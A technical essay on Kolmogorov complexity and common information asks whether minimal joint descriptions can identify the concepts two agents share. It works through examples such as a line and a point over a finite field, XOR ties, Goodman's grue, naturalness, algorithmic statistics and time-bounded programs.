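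The repair that ruled out padding requires each agent's own route to be as short as possible, so it also rules out these descriptions. If the common piece is the line, the second agent's route takes 3,000 bits when 2,000 would be enough. The repair also requires a common piece of 1,000 bits, and there isn't one. Without the repair, the agents share either the line or the point, and program length gives no reason to prefer one. The repair leaves them sharing nothing, even though describing them together saves 1,000 bits.

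The number of ties grows as the agents know more. If they know ten independent lines and ten points, one on each line, the common piece can include either the line or the point from each pair. That gives 1,024 descriptions of the same length.

The proposal's general remedy for missing structure is to add agents, and a third agent breaks the tie. Suppose it knows another random point on the same line. The three agents together take 4,000 bits to describe. A description with the line as its common piece also takes 4,000, while one with the first point as its common piece takes 5,000. But if the third agent knows another line through the same point, the point wins by the same margin. What the first two agents share would then depend on who else is in the comparison. The repair also still rejects the winning piece, because an agent that knows only a point doesn't need 2,000 bits about a line.

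### Agents that see the same thing imperfectly

The earliest examples of the problem were more ordinary than lines over finite fields. Suppose two agents each record the same 10,000 coin tosses with independent errors, so that their records differ in about 1 per cent of places. A joint description saves about 9,200 bits over two separate ones. Gács and Körner (1973) proved a theorem about such cases in *Common information is far less than mutual information*. As the records grow, the length of any string that both agents can reliably compute, each from its own record, becomes a vanishing fraction of the records' length.

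*Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012) gives a new proof of the theorem and states the exception, a joint distribution in the form of a block matrix. In such a distribution, the possible pairs of readings fall into separate groups, and each agent can always tell from its own reading which group the pair belongs to. For example, if both agents sometimes misread the toss but never the coin's colour, they share the colour. If every reading by one agent can occur with every reading by the other, there is only one group and no shared part to extract. Razenshteyn (2011), in *Common information revisited*, proves a quantitative version of the theorem and asks the question in the same form as the proposal, with one message for both agents and a further message for each.

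The noisy records also produce a tie, because either agent's record, errors included, can be the common piece, at 10,000 bits plus about 800 to say where the other record differs. The true sequence of tosses is the natural candidate for what the agents share, but using it makes the description about 100 bits longer than using either record, because each agent then needs about 460 bits for its own errors. Adding agents does help here, since with three records, using the true sequence makes the description about 250 bits shorter than using any single record.

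Gács and Körner worked with random sources, whose information is an average over many possible outcomes. A. A. Muchnik asked the corresponding question about individual strings, and his son's paper, *On common information* (Muchnik, 1998), answers it with a simpler proof based on counting programs. The paper also shows that every sufficiently complex string x has a partner of about the same complexity that shares half of x's bits but has no string in common with x that holds them. So for any sufficiently complex world model, some possible second agent has a model related to it roughly as the point is to the line. This does not show how often two agents that learn from the same world have models related in this way.

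The shared fraction can be much larger than a half. The line and the point belong to a family of examples made of subspaces at right angles to each other. Andrei Romashchenko proved in 2000 that no substantial shared string exists for this family, and Chernov and colleagues give a more combinatorial proof. In a 21-dimensional space over the same field, two such random subspaces of ten dimensions take 110,000 bits each to describe and 120,000 together. They share 100,000 bits, or 91 per cent of what each agent knows, but there is almost nothing that a short program could extract from both.

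One might hope to rescue the proposal by giving each agent a hint. For the line and the point, Chernov and colleagues proved that every string z satisfies

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|line) + 2K(z|point),

up to a logarithmic error. The terms on the right are the lengths of the hints needed to compute z from each side. Two hints of 50 bits can yield a common string of at most about 200 bits, and a 1,000-bit string needs at least 500 bits of hints. A long random string that has nothing to do with either agent doesn't help either, as Muchnik and Romashchenko, in *Stability of Properties of Kolmogorov complexity under Relativization*, show. Giving both agents the same book of random digits would therefore not help them to extract what they share.

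Pairs with the same lengths of 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 bits can differ widely in how much they have in common. One measure is the length of the shortest string that carries 1,000 bits about each side. For the overlapping texts it is 1,000 bits. For some of Muchnik's pairs it is 2,000, which is no better than pasting 1,000 bits of one string onto 1,000 bits of the other. For the line and the point it is 1,500, but only because 2^1000 is a perfect square. In *Algebraic Barriers to Halving Algorithmic Information Quantities in Correlated Strings*, Romashchenko (2025) proved that no such 1,500-bit string exists if the field has a prime number of elements, even one very close to 2^1000. The best trade-off in general is still unknown.

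### A key made by talking

Two parties can turn their mutual information into an actual string if they can communicate. *An operational characterization of mutual information in algorithmic information theory* (Romashchenko and Zimand, 2019) illustrates this with the line and the point. Alice knows the line, Bob knows the point, and an eavesdropper hears everything they say. Alice sends the slope a. Bob knows that his point lies on the line, so he computes the intercept, b = d − ac. Both now have b, which is 1,000 bits long, and the eavesdropper has learned nothing about it because a and b are independent.

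Romashchenko and Zimand proved that for any two strings, not only a line and a point on it, the longest secret key the parties can agree on is as long as the mutual information, up to a logarithmic error. The parties may use randomness, and they must know the complexity of each string and of the pair. In the usual method, Alice sends Bob a digest of her string that is just long enough for him to reconstruct the whole string from his own. Both then extract from her string a key that is independent of the digest.

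For the line and the point, Alice and Bob must exchange about 1,000 bits to get even a key that is a small fixed fraction of the mutual information. Caillat-Grenier and colleagues proved that for a full-length key, one of them must send nearly all of those bits. This follows from the same theorem that produced the tie. Together, the messages and a full-length key account for everything that links the line and the point, so they must contain the whole of one or the other. In the example, the slope and the intercept are the whole line, so Alice and Bob obtain a common string only after Bob has learned everything Alice knew.

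The key is a string of the length expected from the mutual information, and both agents have access to it, so it has the properties that a shared component was supposed to have under the proposal. But the key isn't unique. If Alice sends the intercept, the slope can be the key, and if Bob sends c, Alice can compute d and they can use that. Both parties must be able to compute the key, and it must look random to anyone who has read the messages, but it doesn't have to represent any feature of the world.

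As a defender could point out, the intercept does describe the line, and people also come to share concepts by talking. But Bob learns where the line is from Alice's message and from knowing that the point lies on her line, and the length of the key reflects neither. Two parties who exchanged passwords would do as well by this measure as two who taught each other about strawberries. So the key is an instance of the objection, and a purer one than the random table that served as both star chart and cipher key. Both agents had that table before anyone compared them, while Alice and Bob's string depends on who speaks and what they choose to send. Romashchenko and Zimand's theorem gives mutual information a practical meaning, as the number of secret bits two parties could produce, but that number is not the size of a concept they already share.

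### The same strings regrouped

Even a string that two agents do share may disappear if they exchange some of what they know. This follows from a theorem in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025), which develops a theory of how concepts split, merge and shift their boundaries, as the concept of a planet did when astronomers excluded Pluto. Hu treats concepts as strings linked by short rules, so that any two strings in a group of three are enough to recover the third. A string that belongs to two groups joins them, and Hu calls it a bridge. In this theory, a concept can expand when the other strings can be regrouped around a new bridge, but Hu proves that a new bridge doesn't always exist.

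The proof takes random numbers A, C and Z from a field with a prime number of elements, and sets B = ZA and D = Z + C. If A and B are on one side and C and D on the other, Z is a bridge, because it equals both B/A and D − C. If instead A and C are on one side and B and D on the other, Hu shows that no string can serve as a bridge. This is because eliminating Z gives D = B/A + C, so the point (B, D) lies on the line with slope 1/A and intercept C.

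With 1,000-bit numbers, each side takes 2,000 bits to describe and both together take 3,000, under either grouping. An agent that knows A and B shares Z with an agent that knows C and D. If the first agent trades B for C, a joint description still saves 1,000 bits, but no string holds those bits any longer. An engineer who had identified Z as a shared concept would lose it after the exchange, even though the description lengths would stay the same.

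## Green and grue: equally short ways to divide the same information

The line and the point tied because no string held what they had in common, but ties also arise when such a string exists. In the strawberry example, moving B into the common piece left the total at about 1,600 bits, and moving C in as well keeps it there. Each agent's own piece then shrinks to a selector of a few bits, such as "take the first output", and the common piece becomes the entire joint description, so the two agents share everything according to the proposal's formula.

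The earlier repair, which requires each agent's route to be as short as possible, excludes this description. So does the simpler rule of picking, from among the shortest descriptions, the one with the smallest common piece. The common piece has to account for the whole saving of 400 bits, so it can't be shorter than 400 bits, and A is exactly 400 bits long.

The rule of picking the smallest common piece is inexact. Taking one bit of A out of the common piece adds only one bit to the total, since both agents then need a copy. Allowing for the usual logarithmic error of about ten bits, the smallest common piece has about 390 bits, and the rule doesn't determine which ten to leave out. This matters little for a component of 400 bits, but a concept that takes only ten bits could be left out of the common piece entirely.

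### Any two of three strings

Knowing which information two agents share doesn't determine how to divide it into concepts. Suppose two agents share 2,000 random bits, and an engineer regards these as two concepts, a and b, of 1,000 bits each. Let c be their bitwise XOR, the string that has a 1 wherever a and b differ and a 0 wherever they agree. XORing c with either a or b gives the other. So the pairs {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} each take 2,000 bits, and each is enough to compute all three strings. Within each pair, neither string carries any information about the other. The string c seems to be the derived one only because this example starts with a and b. Someone who started with a and c would define b as their XOR.

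Three independent strings have seven XOR combinations (the strings themselves, the XOR of each pair, and the XOR of all three). There are 35 ways to choose three of these combinations. In seven of those sets, one string is the XOR of the other two, so those sets lose information. Each of the other 28 takes 3,000 bits and is enough to recover all three original strings. With four strings there are 840 such sets, and with ten there are about 10^23.

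Other rules work as well as XOR. One part could consist of the first halves of a and b, and the other of the second halves. This is like the half strawberry joined to half a table, which adding a second agent was supposed to rule out. But if both agents contain all 2,000 bits, every way of dividing the first agent's copy works equally well for the second agent's.

### Goodman's colours

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a puzzle with the same structure, the "new riddle of induction". An object is grue if it is green and examined before a certain future time t, or blue and not examined before t. "Bleen" is the same with the colours exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" predict different colours for emeralds first examined after t.

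For stones that are all either green or blue, grue is the XOR of "green" and "first examined after t":

| Stone | Green | First examined after t | Grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and green | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Early and blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late and green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Late and blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each column is the XOR of the other two. Whether a color's definition mentions a time depends on which color words a language starts with, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before t, or bleen and not examined before t, so their definition of green would mention a time. Rudolf Carnap's objection that grue is suspect because its definition mentions a time therefore doesn't separate grue from green.

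If both the colours and the dates are random, the three columns behave exactly like a, b and c. If the stones are listed in the order people examined them, the date column is a run of 0s followed by a run of 1s, which takes about ten bits for 1,000 stones. Then "green and grue" is no longer one of the shortest pairs, at 2,000 bits, but "green and date" still ties with "grue and date" at about 1,010.

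This tie is milder than Goodman's riddle in one respect. His two generalizations make incompatible predictions, whereas "green and date" and "grue and date" store the same predictions about every stone. A problem arises when someone uses one part without the other. An engineer might find the grue component, check it against a thousand early stones and label it "green". It would then give the wrong colour for every late stone.

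### Determinations and excess information

In Hu's linked groups of strings, which he calls determinations, you can recover any member from the others, just as you can with a, b and c. Hu also proves that the shortest string that turns a and b into a determination is as long as the larger of K(a|b) and K(b|a), up to a logarithmic error. That is 1,000 bits here, so c is about as short as such a string can be.

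Hu judges a division of a whole W into parts P and Q by its excess information, K(P) + K(Q) − K(W). Excess can come from overlap between the parts or from material in the parts that wasn't in the whole. Suppose W is the 2,000 bits of a and b. Dividing W into a and W itself has an excess of 1,000 bits, all of it overlap. Dividing W into a random 2,000-bit key and the encrypted version of W has an excess of 2,000 bits. The key and the encrypted text share no information, so this excess comes from the key, which wasn't in W.

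Hu takes low excess as the mark of a natural division, but {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} all have an excess of zero. So does the division of W into everything and nothing, which Hu recognizes as trivial. He answers that a concept must come with a working method of compression, and that a part covering all of W will lose data to any competing part that compresses that data better with the computing power available. That might well keep concepts separate in practice, but the outcome then depends on which compression methods the competing parts happen to have rather than on minimal length.

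The number of ties is limited. If a division has an excess of at most L bits, then someone who already has W needs only about L more bits to specify the parts, and there are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of up to L bits. Allowing for the logarithmic error, Hu concludes that W has at most 2^(L + O(log K(W))) divisions with an excess of at most L. Each extra bit of permitted excess doubles this bound, which is far above one even when L is zero. If the error term is twice the logarithm, a whole of 2,000 bits could have up to four million divisions with no excess.

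A version of this problem arises in machine-learning work on disentanglement, which tries to separate data into independent factors. Researchers have proved that data generally don't identify the true factors without a further assumption. Hu proposes a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity as that assumption. This would rule out many contrived factors, but it wouldn't distinguish between a, b and c, which are equally complex.

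Hu also singles out a division by attaching a small sample, or ground, to each part. For example, one person can point to the cat in the first frame of a video, and another can then follow it through the rest. The best division is the one whose parts take the fewest bits to describe when each part's ground is given. Suppose the grounds are the first 50 bits of a and the first 50 bits of b. Then {a, b} takes 950 + 950 = 1,900 bits and {a, c} takes 1,950. This favours {a, b} over {a, c} but doesn't single it out, because a string made of the first 50 bits of a and the remaining bits of c also takes 1,900 bits when paired with b. That string is to a what grue is to green, since it matches a throughout the sample and switches to c afterwards. Grounds work better for the cat because it looks much the same in later frames, so the sample helps to describe the rest of it, whereas a sample of a random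 string helps to describe only the bits it contains.

### Letting the programming language decide

On any particular machine, one of the tied descriptions will probably be a few bits shorter than the others, and which one depends on the machine's built-in operations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives an example in Python, where a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines and one that prints ten zeros and then ones takes six. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the second, grue-like sequence has the shorter program. Such a machine might have a print command that flips every digit after the tenth, so the same two-line program would print ten zeros and then ones.

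*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) compares a language built on grue to a programming language that replaces multiplication with the built-in function F(x,y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer could still multiply in this language, because xy is half of F(x,y) − F(x,0) − F(0,y). Writing that definition takes a fixed number of bits, once, and this number is the constant in the invariance theorem.

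The constant still matters for these ties as the models get longer, although the usual defence for whole world models is that it becomes negligible. Converting {a, b} into {a, c} takes a single XOR, and the instruction for it is the same length whether the strings have a thousand bits or a billion. So the difference between the two descriptions can stay below the constant however much the agents know. The constant also matters for small components. A colour test that takes 30 bits on one machine may take five on another that has it built in, and the invariance theorem allows this even if the full models have millions of bits.

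Another defence is that the choice of language matters less and less as evidence accumulates. It comes from Solomonoff prediction, a theory in which a hypothesis's prior probability halves with each extra bit in its program. Predictors built on different machines converge as they receive more data. Neth objects that no computer can carry out the exact method and that computable approximations don't always converge, so its defenders must give up either convergence or practical use.

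Even exact convergence comes too late to solve Goodman's riddle. *Law without law* (2017), an attempt to derive physics from the states of observers, describes a test for whether the last bit of an observer's state is 1, and a modified test that reverses the result once the state is longer than N bits. The paper's convergence theorem covers both tests, but only for sufficiently long states, so an observer whose state is shorter than N bits can't use it to decide which test to trust. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) states the general result that the choice of language can outweigh any finite amount of data.

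Even convergence would not show that two agents share concepts, because convergence is agreement about predictions. An agent whose parts are "green and date" already makes the same predictions as one whose parts are "grue and date", so more data cannot distinguish them.

*The Relativity of Induction* points out that whichever language we choose as the default becomes the simplest by its own measure, so we can't use simplicity to choose the language either. Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because people have used it, or words that apply to the same things, in many more past predictions. He called this entrenchment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes good induction depend on the language people have used. One could apply the same rule to world models by fixing a machine and a code library that reflect human usage. Hu suggests that communities publish theirs, and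 accepts that different communities may choose different ones. Whether two agents share green or grue then depends partly on the community that compares them.

### Letting nature decide

The philosopher David Lewis thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Sider, in *Lewis on Naturalness*, contrasts being a deer with being "either a deer or a chair or a coin in my pocket". Lewis held that a few properties, perhaps including electric charge, are perfectly natural, and that we find them mainly through physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, he counts one property as more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones is shorter and less complex.

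Lewis in effect proposes a programming language whose basic terms name natural properties. If that language can define green, grue should have the longer definition, because its ordinary definition adds blue and a date. Theodore Sider worries that green and grue both have only infinitely long definitions in such terms, which would make them tie again. Pruss (2021), in *Naturalness and induction*, argues that Lewis's idea fails because green is messy too. Roughly, a green thing emits or reflects light with a strong enough peak near 540 nanometres. But some objects, such as a red LED that looks white when it is off, emit one colour and reflect another, so a definition must combine the two under "normal conditions". This is a good objection to any rule that relies only on highly natural properties, but it is less damaging to a tie-breaker, which only requires green to be more natural than grue.

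A bigger difficulty is that nobody has the list of perfectly natural properties, and the list itself may contain ties. For example, "and" and "or" can each be defined using the other together with "not". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sider argues that either "and" or "or" belongs to the world's fundamental structure, which leaves open which of them does. The properties fundamental to physics also may not be the right ones to generalize from. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* gives separate names to the properties that fill naturalness's metaphysical roles and to those, such as green, that guide induction.

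Naturalness can also give the wrong answer about people. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. "The correct side of the road" in Sweden is a grue-like concept because it means left before that date and right from then on. The program is equally short whether it uses "correct side" and the date or "left" and the date. Under Lewis's rule, we would presumably choose "left", but Swedish drivers share the concept of the correct side and rely on it every day.

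### Letting use decide

The Swedish example suggests looking at what agents do with their information. Suppose one of an agent's tasks depends only on a. The descriptions are still about equally long, because one that stores b and c can compute a with one extra instruction. But the task must then read 2,000 bits, instead of the 1,000 it would need if a were stored separately. The table shows how many bits various tasks must read.

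| Stored pair | Task that uses a | Task that uses b | Task that uses c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| a and c | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| b and c | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If we require every task's route to be as short as possible, a task that uses a alone rules out {b, c}. We need a second task that uses b alone to rule out {a, c} and leave {a, b}. The theory of condensation develops this idea of scoring parts by the questions they answer.

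Use is a better tie-breaker than language or nature because it shows in behaviour. If changing b never changes an agent's answers in some task, the task doesn't depend on b, whatever machine we use to measure program lengths. Use also gives sensible results in both examples. Matching a stone to a green dress depends on the stone's colour and not on when anyone first examined it, while deciding where to drive in Sweden depends on the correct side.

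But the answer depends on the list of tasks. If the agents also have a task that uses c alone, and all three tasks matter equally, each pair requires 4,000 bits of reading, so the pairs tie again. Storing all three strings would reduce the reading to 3,000 bits but make the description 1,000 bits longer than necessary. Adding another agent with different tasks can also change what we say the first two share, as it did with the line and the point.

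Goodman's riddle also remains for anyone who only watches the agents. An agent that sorts stones by green and one that sorts them by grue put every stone in the same box until t. Someone who can run the agents doesn't have to wait until t to tell them apart, because they can show each agent a green stone with a false date after t.

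## Shortest programs that search instead of describing

*Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* argues that a single description can combine two equally short ones, so nobody has to choose between them. Suppose one near-shortest description of some data x first produces a string S₁ and then computes x from it, and another does the same with a different string S₂. Then there is also a near-shortest description that produces both strings and computes x from the two together. Two agents that had compressed the same observations in different ways could therefore pool their concepts, and the combined description would still be near-shortest.

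The essay's example is a person. With unlimited computing power, one could model them at the level of quantum fields, or at the level of beliefs, preferences and imperfect planning. S₁ would be a library of physics routines, and S₂ a library for modelling agents. If each library leads to a near-shortest program for our observations of the person, there is a third near-shortest program that contains both libraries.

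### The argument

The derivation uses only the chain rule, and every step has the usual logarithmic error.

- By assumption, K(S₁) + K(x|S₁) ≈ K(x). The left side is K(S₁,x), which also equals K(x) + K(S₁|x). So K(S₁|x) ≈ 0, which means that a short program can recover S₁ from the data.
- The same holds for S₂, so K(S₁,S₂|x) ≈ 0.
- Adding both strings to the data therefore costs almost nothing: K(x,S₁,S₂) ≈ K(x).
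- Applying the chain rule in the other direction gives K(x) ≈ K(S₁,S₂) + K(x|S₁,S₂).

The right side of the last line is the length of a program that generates both strings and then computes the data from them.

The converse of the first step also holds, so any string that a short program can compute from x satisfies the assumption. If x is 2,000 random bits, its first half qualifies as S₁, and so does every third bit, or the whole of x in reverse. If x consists of the strings a and b from the XOR example, then a, b and c all qualify. The result removes the tie by including every tied string in the description instead of choosing one, and each addition can lengthen the description by another ten bits or so. With hundreds of additions, the description is no longer near-shortest, which is roughly what one commenter on the essay suspected.

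The essay calls the result "kind of toy". The best compressions of real data would probably begin by defining new languages or libraries for later parts to use, so the parts wouldn't be self-contained programs, as the argument assumes they are.

### A string that is present but idle

Several commenters doubted that the combined program uses both strings. One compared it to driving from San Francisco to Seattle with the keys to two cars, where the second key only adds a little weight. Similarly, a program could generate S₁ and S₂, throw S₂ away and compute x from S₁.

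A near-shortest program can't compute S₂ and then throw it away if S₁ and S₂ are independent. Suppose x takes 10,000 bits, S₁ takes 3,000 and S₂ takes 2,000. Because the two strings are independent, they take 5,000 bits together, which leaves 5,000 for computing x from them. Computing x from S₁ alone takes 7,000 bits, so a program that throws S₂ away needs 12,000 in total and isn't near-shortest. In general, having S₂ as well as S₁ shortens the last stage by K(S₂|S₁). Nobody knows how large K(S₂|S₁) is for the two libraries in the human example. It would be about zero if a short program could derive the agent-modelling library from the physics library.

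Another commenter raised an objection that this reply doesn't address. A program could compute x from S₁ in the ordinary way, keep S₁, and then search for S₂ by enumerating programs. Only a few near-shortest programs output x, so a short index can pick out the one that passes through S₂. S₂ then plays no part in explaining x. The commenter adds that for some data, all the near-shortest programs that pass through both strings might work this way.

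Independence rules out an idle S₂, but it doesn't rule out search, as the usual proof of the chain rule shows. Here is one way to describe x in 5,000 bits, given S₁ and S₂. Run every program of up to about 10,000 bits in parallel, and keep only the outputs that consist of S₁, S₂ and some third string. There are at most about 2^5000 of these, so a 5,000-bit number picks out the one whose third string is x. This program has the right length and needs both strings, but it uses them only to filter a list. It never runs a physics routine or attributes a belief to anybody. (A proof about natural latents, strings that hold all the information linking several observations, contains a similar enumeration.)

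The reply therefore shows that both strings carry information about x. It does not show that any near-shortest program uses them as libraries, which pooling concepts would require.

### Separating structure from noise

Searches cause more trouble in algorithmic statistics, a theory of what counts as a good explanation of a single string. Its central idea, which goes back to Kolmogorov in the 1970s, is to split a shortest description into structure and noise. Grünwald and Vitányi call the structural part the meaningful information. If the split worked, it would answer much of the objection to the proposal, because accidental detail would end up in the noise and agents that shared structure would share concepts.

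In this theory, an explanation of x is a finite set A that contains x. One describes x by giving a program that lists A, followed by x's position in the list, which takes K(A) + log|A| bits. The set is a sufficient statistic if this total is about K(x), so that describing x in two parts takes almost no extra bits. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) gives the example of strings with a 0 in every odd position. Suppose x is a 1,000-bit string of this kind, with random bits in the even positions. The set of all 1,000-bit strings that follow this rule takes about ten bits to describe, mostly to specify the length, and x's position in the set takes another 500, which specify the random bits.

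Many sets can be sufficient for the same string. If x is random, the set of all strings with the same left half is sufficient, and so is the set of all strings with the same right half, although the two halves are unrelated. When the aim is to predict further data, Milovanov (2018), in *Algorithmic statistics, prediction and machine learning*, takes the union of all good sets. For a random string of n bits, this union contains every string of n bits. The set that contains only x is also always sufficient, but it treats all of x as structure. The goal is therefore to find a minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest sufficient set.

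Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (2004), gave a strong justification for seeking good explanations by looking for short two-part descriptions. Ideally, x is a typical member of the set that explains it, with no regularities left over. Nobody can compute how much is left over, but people can compare the lengths of the two-part descriptions they have found. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that if some set leaves at most β bits of regularity unexplained, then another set, no more complex, also leaves at most β bits unexplained and gives a two-part description within β bits of the shortest, up to logarithmic errors.

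### What the structure turns out to be

In ordinary cases a minimal sufficient statistic contains very little. For example, suppose a string repeats a random 400-bit pattern a thousand times. The set of all strings that repeat some 400-bit pattern a thousand times has a short description and 2^400 members, so it is a sufficient statistic for that string. The only structure is then the repetition, and the pattern counts as noise. 400 bits of beliefs about strawberries could also count as noise, if they record facts that could easily have been different.

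Gács and colleagues found a more extreme result for programs that list a set without ever indicating that the list is complete, provided one can compute the approximate logarithm of the set's size. Under this rule, the set of all strings of complexity at most k is a minimal sufficient statistic for every x with K(x) = k, so this statistic depends only on the complexity of x. An initial stretch of the digits of π therefore has the same "structure" as most random strings of the same complexity, which are far shorter.

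Suppose we require the program to list the whole set and halt. The set of all strings of complexity at most k then takes about k bits to describe, because anyone with the complete list could find a string that isn't on it, which must have complexity greater than k. A two-part description using the whole set would take nearly 2k bits, so the set is no longer sufficient. Certain subsets of it are still sufficient, and *Algorithmic statistics: forty years later* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) explains how to construct them.

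- Run all programs of up to m bits in parallel and list their outputs in order of appearance, without repeats. Let Ω_m be the number of strings that eventually appear.
- Write Ω_m as a sum of different powers of two, largest first, and cut the list into consecutive pieces of those sizes. If Ω_m were 13, the pieces would contain eight strings, then four, then one.
- The piece that contains x is a standard description of x.

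A piece with 2^j members takes about m − j bits to describe, and picking out x within it takes another j bits. When m = K(x), the total is about K(x), so the piece is sufficient.

The number Ω_m gives information about which programs halt. Anyone who knows m and Ω_m can run the programs until Ω_m different strings have appeared, and then know that no others will. By then, every program that ever halts will have done so, apart from some whose lengths are close to m. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in general which programs halt, so no method can compute Ω_m for every m.

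The theorem applies to any standard description B cut from the list for m. If i is the complexity of B, then K(B|Ω_i) and K(Ω_i|B) are both O(log m). This means that, up to O(log m) bits, B contains the first i bits' worth of halting information and nothing else.

This also applies to nonstandard descriptions. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that for any set A that explains x, some standard description of x is no more complex than A, gives a total description length no greater than A does, and is easy to compute from A, all up to logarithmic errors. Suppose A is a minimal sufficient statistic and even slightly simpler sets give much longer descriptions. Then the standard description can't be much simpler than A, so the two contain the same information, which is Ω_i.

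The minimal sufficient statistics of two different recordings may give the same structure, and that structure has more to do with computability than with music. Vereshchagin and Shen write that this "looks like a failure", because they had hoped that finding the statistic would restore the sound of an old recording. If the recording were digitized with all its dust and scratches, the statistic might be the original performance and the scratches would be noise.

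With two agents, this produces a shared component that passes the proposal's test. Suppose each agent's world model has a minimal sufficient statistic equivalent to Ω₁₀₀₀, and the models are otherwise independent. A short program can compute Ω₁₀₀₀ from either model, so describing them together saves about 1,000 bits. Unlike the line and the point, these agents have a string in common, and using it keeps each agent's own description as short as possible. Yet one model might be about strawberries and the other about buses, and neither agent needs any beliefs about which programs halt.

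Such agents would be extremely rare. Vereshchagin and Shen show that the probability of a randomized program producing an n-bit string whose structure needs more than α bits is at most 2^−α times a power of n. They credit the explanation to Levin. It is the same argument that ruled out lucky matches with a fixed table, applied to the sequence that records which programs halt. Gács and colleagues add that for the first 99.9 per cent of the list of strings of complexity at most k, the structure takes about as many bits as writing down k. So for world models that arise in ordinary ways, the more likely problem is that they have hardly any structure to share.

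Whether minimal sufficient statistics are equivalent to halting information depends on the size of the permitted errors. Bauwens (2009), in *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models and initial segments*, keeps every error below a constant, and some strings then have minimal sufficient statistics containing other information that amounts to a fixed fraction of the string's length. Bauwens also defines a slightly looser kind of sufficient statistic, with a tolerance that grows far more slowly than a logarithm, and the minimal ones are then equivalent to halting information again.

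### Requiring programs that always finish

One remedy is to restrict the programs that connect data with explanations. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi (2006) needs such a restriction even to define structure when models are functions instead of sets, so he uses total functions, which give an answer for every input. If any program could serve as a model, including one that runs forever on some inputs, a universal interpreter would be a model of everything. The shortest program for x would then count as noise, and almost nothing would count as structure.

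Vereshchagin and Shen extend the restriction to the step from the data to the model. The total conditional complexity CT(A|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes A from x and also halts on every other input. A is a strong model of x if this length is small. Ordinary K(A|x) is small for every sufficient statistic, but the corresponding program may wait for an event, such as a particular string appearing on a list, that would never happen with a different input.

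A strong model is roughly one class in a simple sorting of strings. For example, "all strings with the same first half as x" is a strong model because a short program can sort every string by its first half. Standard descriptions needn't be such classes, because their boundaries depend on when programs halt.

Vereshchagin and Shen give a case in which this makes the right distinction. They take a 2k-bit string y of complexity k that has no good explanation simpler than itself, and append 2k random bits. The natural model is the set of all strings of the same length that start with y, and it is strong. No standard description of about the same complexity and size is strong, if a simple program produced the list it comes from. Ordinary conditional complexity can't separate the natural model from these descriptions, because both contain the same information as Ω_k.

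Some strings lose a good explanation under this requirement. For example, an ordinary set of complexity 1,000, with 2^1000 members, is sufficient for a certain string of 3,000 bits and complexity 2,000. But a strong model of that complexity needs about 2^2000 members, even if the total program is allowed to be up to 1,000 bits long. The two-part description then takes 3,000 bits, which is no shorter than the string itself. Vereshchagin and Shen call such strings "strange". A simple random process almost never produces one, so the loss is small in practice.

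Another consequence is that a string and its shortest program may no longer contain the same information, since there may be no short total program that turns the shortest program into the string. A string's minimal strong sufficient statistic may also not be unique. Vereshchagin and Shen left open in 2016 whether short total programs can always translate between two such statistics of the same string. Their positive answer covers only the case where one of the two is minimal among all sufficient statistics, strong or not.

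The main weakness of requiring totality here is that a total program can still search. It can run every program of up to 1,000 bits for 2^(2^1000) steps each and then stop, whatever the input. If the description of a human through beliefs and preferences finishes running within some such limit, a total program can find the agent-modelling library by enumeration, as the commenter described. Requiring totality also doesn't break the earlier ties, because XOR always halts, so a, b and c remain interchangeable.

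### Limiting the running time

A more direct remedy is to count only programs that output x within t steps. In his first paper on complexity, Kolmogorov called it a drawback that the definition leaves out the effort of producing the object from the program.

A time limit on programs removes nearly all the halting information they can use. Vereshchagin and Shen measure time on a scale B(i), the largest whole number of complexity at most i, which grows faster than any computable function. Up to logarithmic errors, a string whose minimal sufficient statistic takes i bits has near-shortest programs that need about B(i) steps. Any limit that a fixed program can compute from the data's length n stays below B(log n + a constant), so programs that obey it can use only on the order of log n bits of halting information. Under such a limit, the agents that shared Ω₁₀₀₀ would need longer descriptions,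 and a joint description would no longer save 1,000 bits by sharing Ω₁₀₀₀.

A drawback of a time limit is that somebody must choose both the limit and the machine. A one-tape machine may need the square of the time that a multi-tape machine needs, so changing machines alters the limit as well as adding a constant to the program lengths.

The choice of time limit can also change how much two agents share. Charles Bennett, whom Vereshchagin and Shen quote, gives the example of a table with the positions of the moon and planets for every day of a century. The table contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions, but it saves its owner from recalculating the later positions. Suppose two agents predict tides from the same moon, and one stores the table while the other stores the equations. They share nearly everything if the limit leaves enough time to calculate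 the table from the equations, and much less if it doesn't.

A realistic time limit also undermines the chain rule, and the interoperability argument with it. Let S₁ be a pair of random 1,000-bit primes and let x be their product. Describing x through the primes takes about 2,000 bits, which is near the minimum, and multiplying them is quick. The argument's first step also requires a short program that recovers the primes from x. Without a time limit, a short program can do this by trying every possible divisor. With a limit of, say, a trillion steps, trial division wouldn't come close to finishing. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no short program could recover the primes in time, so the first step would fail.

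Even a strict limit on running time still allows short searches. A computer can run each of the roughly one billion 30-bit programs for a few steps, so the shortest program could still find a small component by enumeration.

In the example of the human, simulating a person's quantum fields would take far more steps than applying a library of beliefs and preferences. A step limit set between the two would exclude the physics description and keep the psychological one. Most people would probably welcome that result, but the limit would exclude the physics description only because it is slow, even if it predicted the person just as well.

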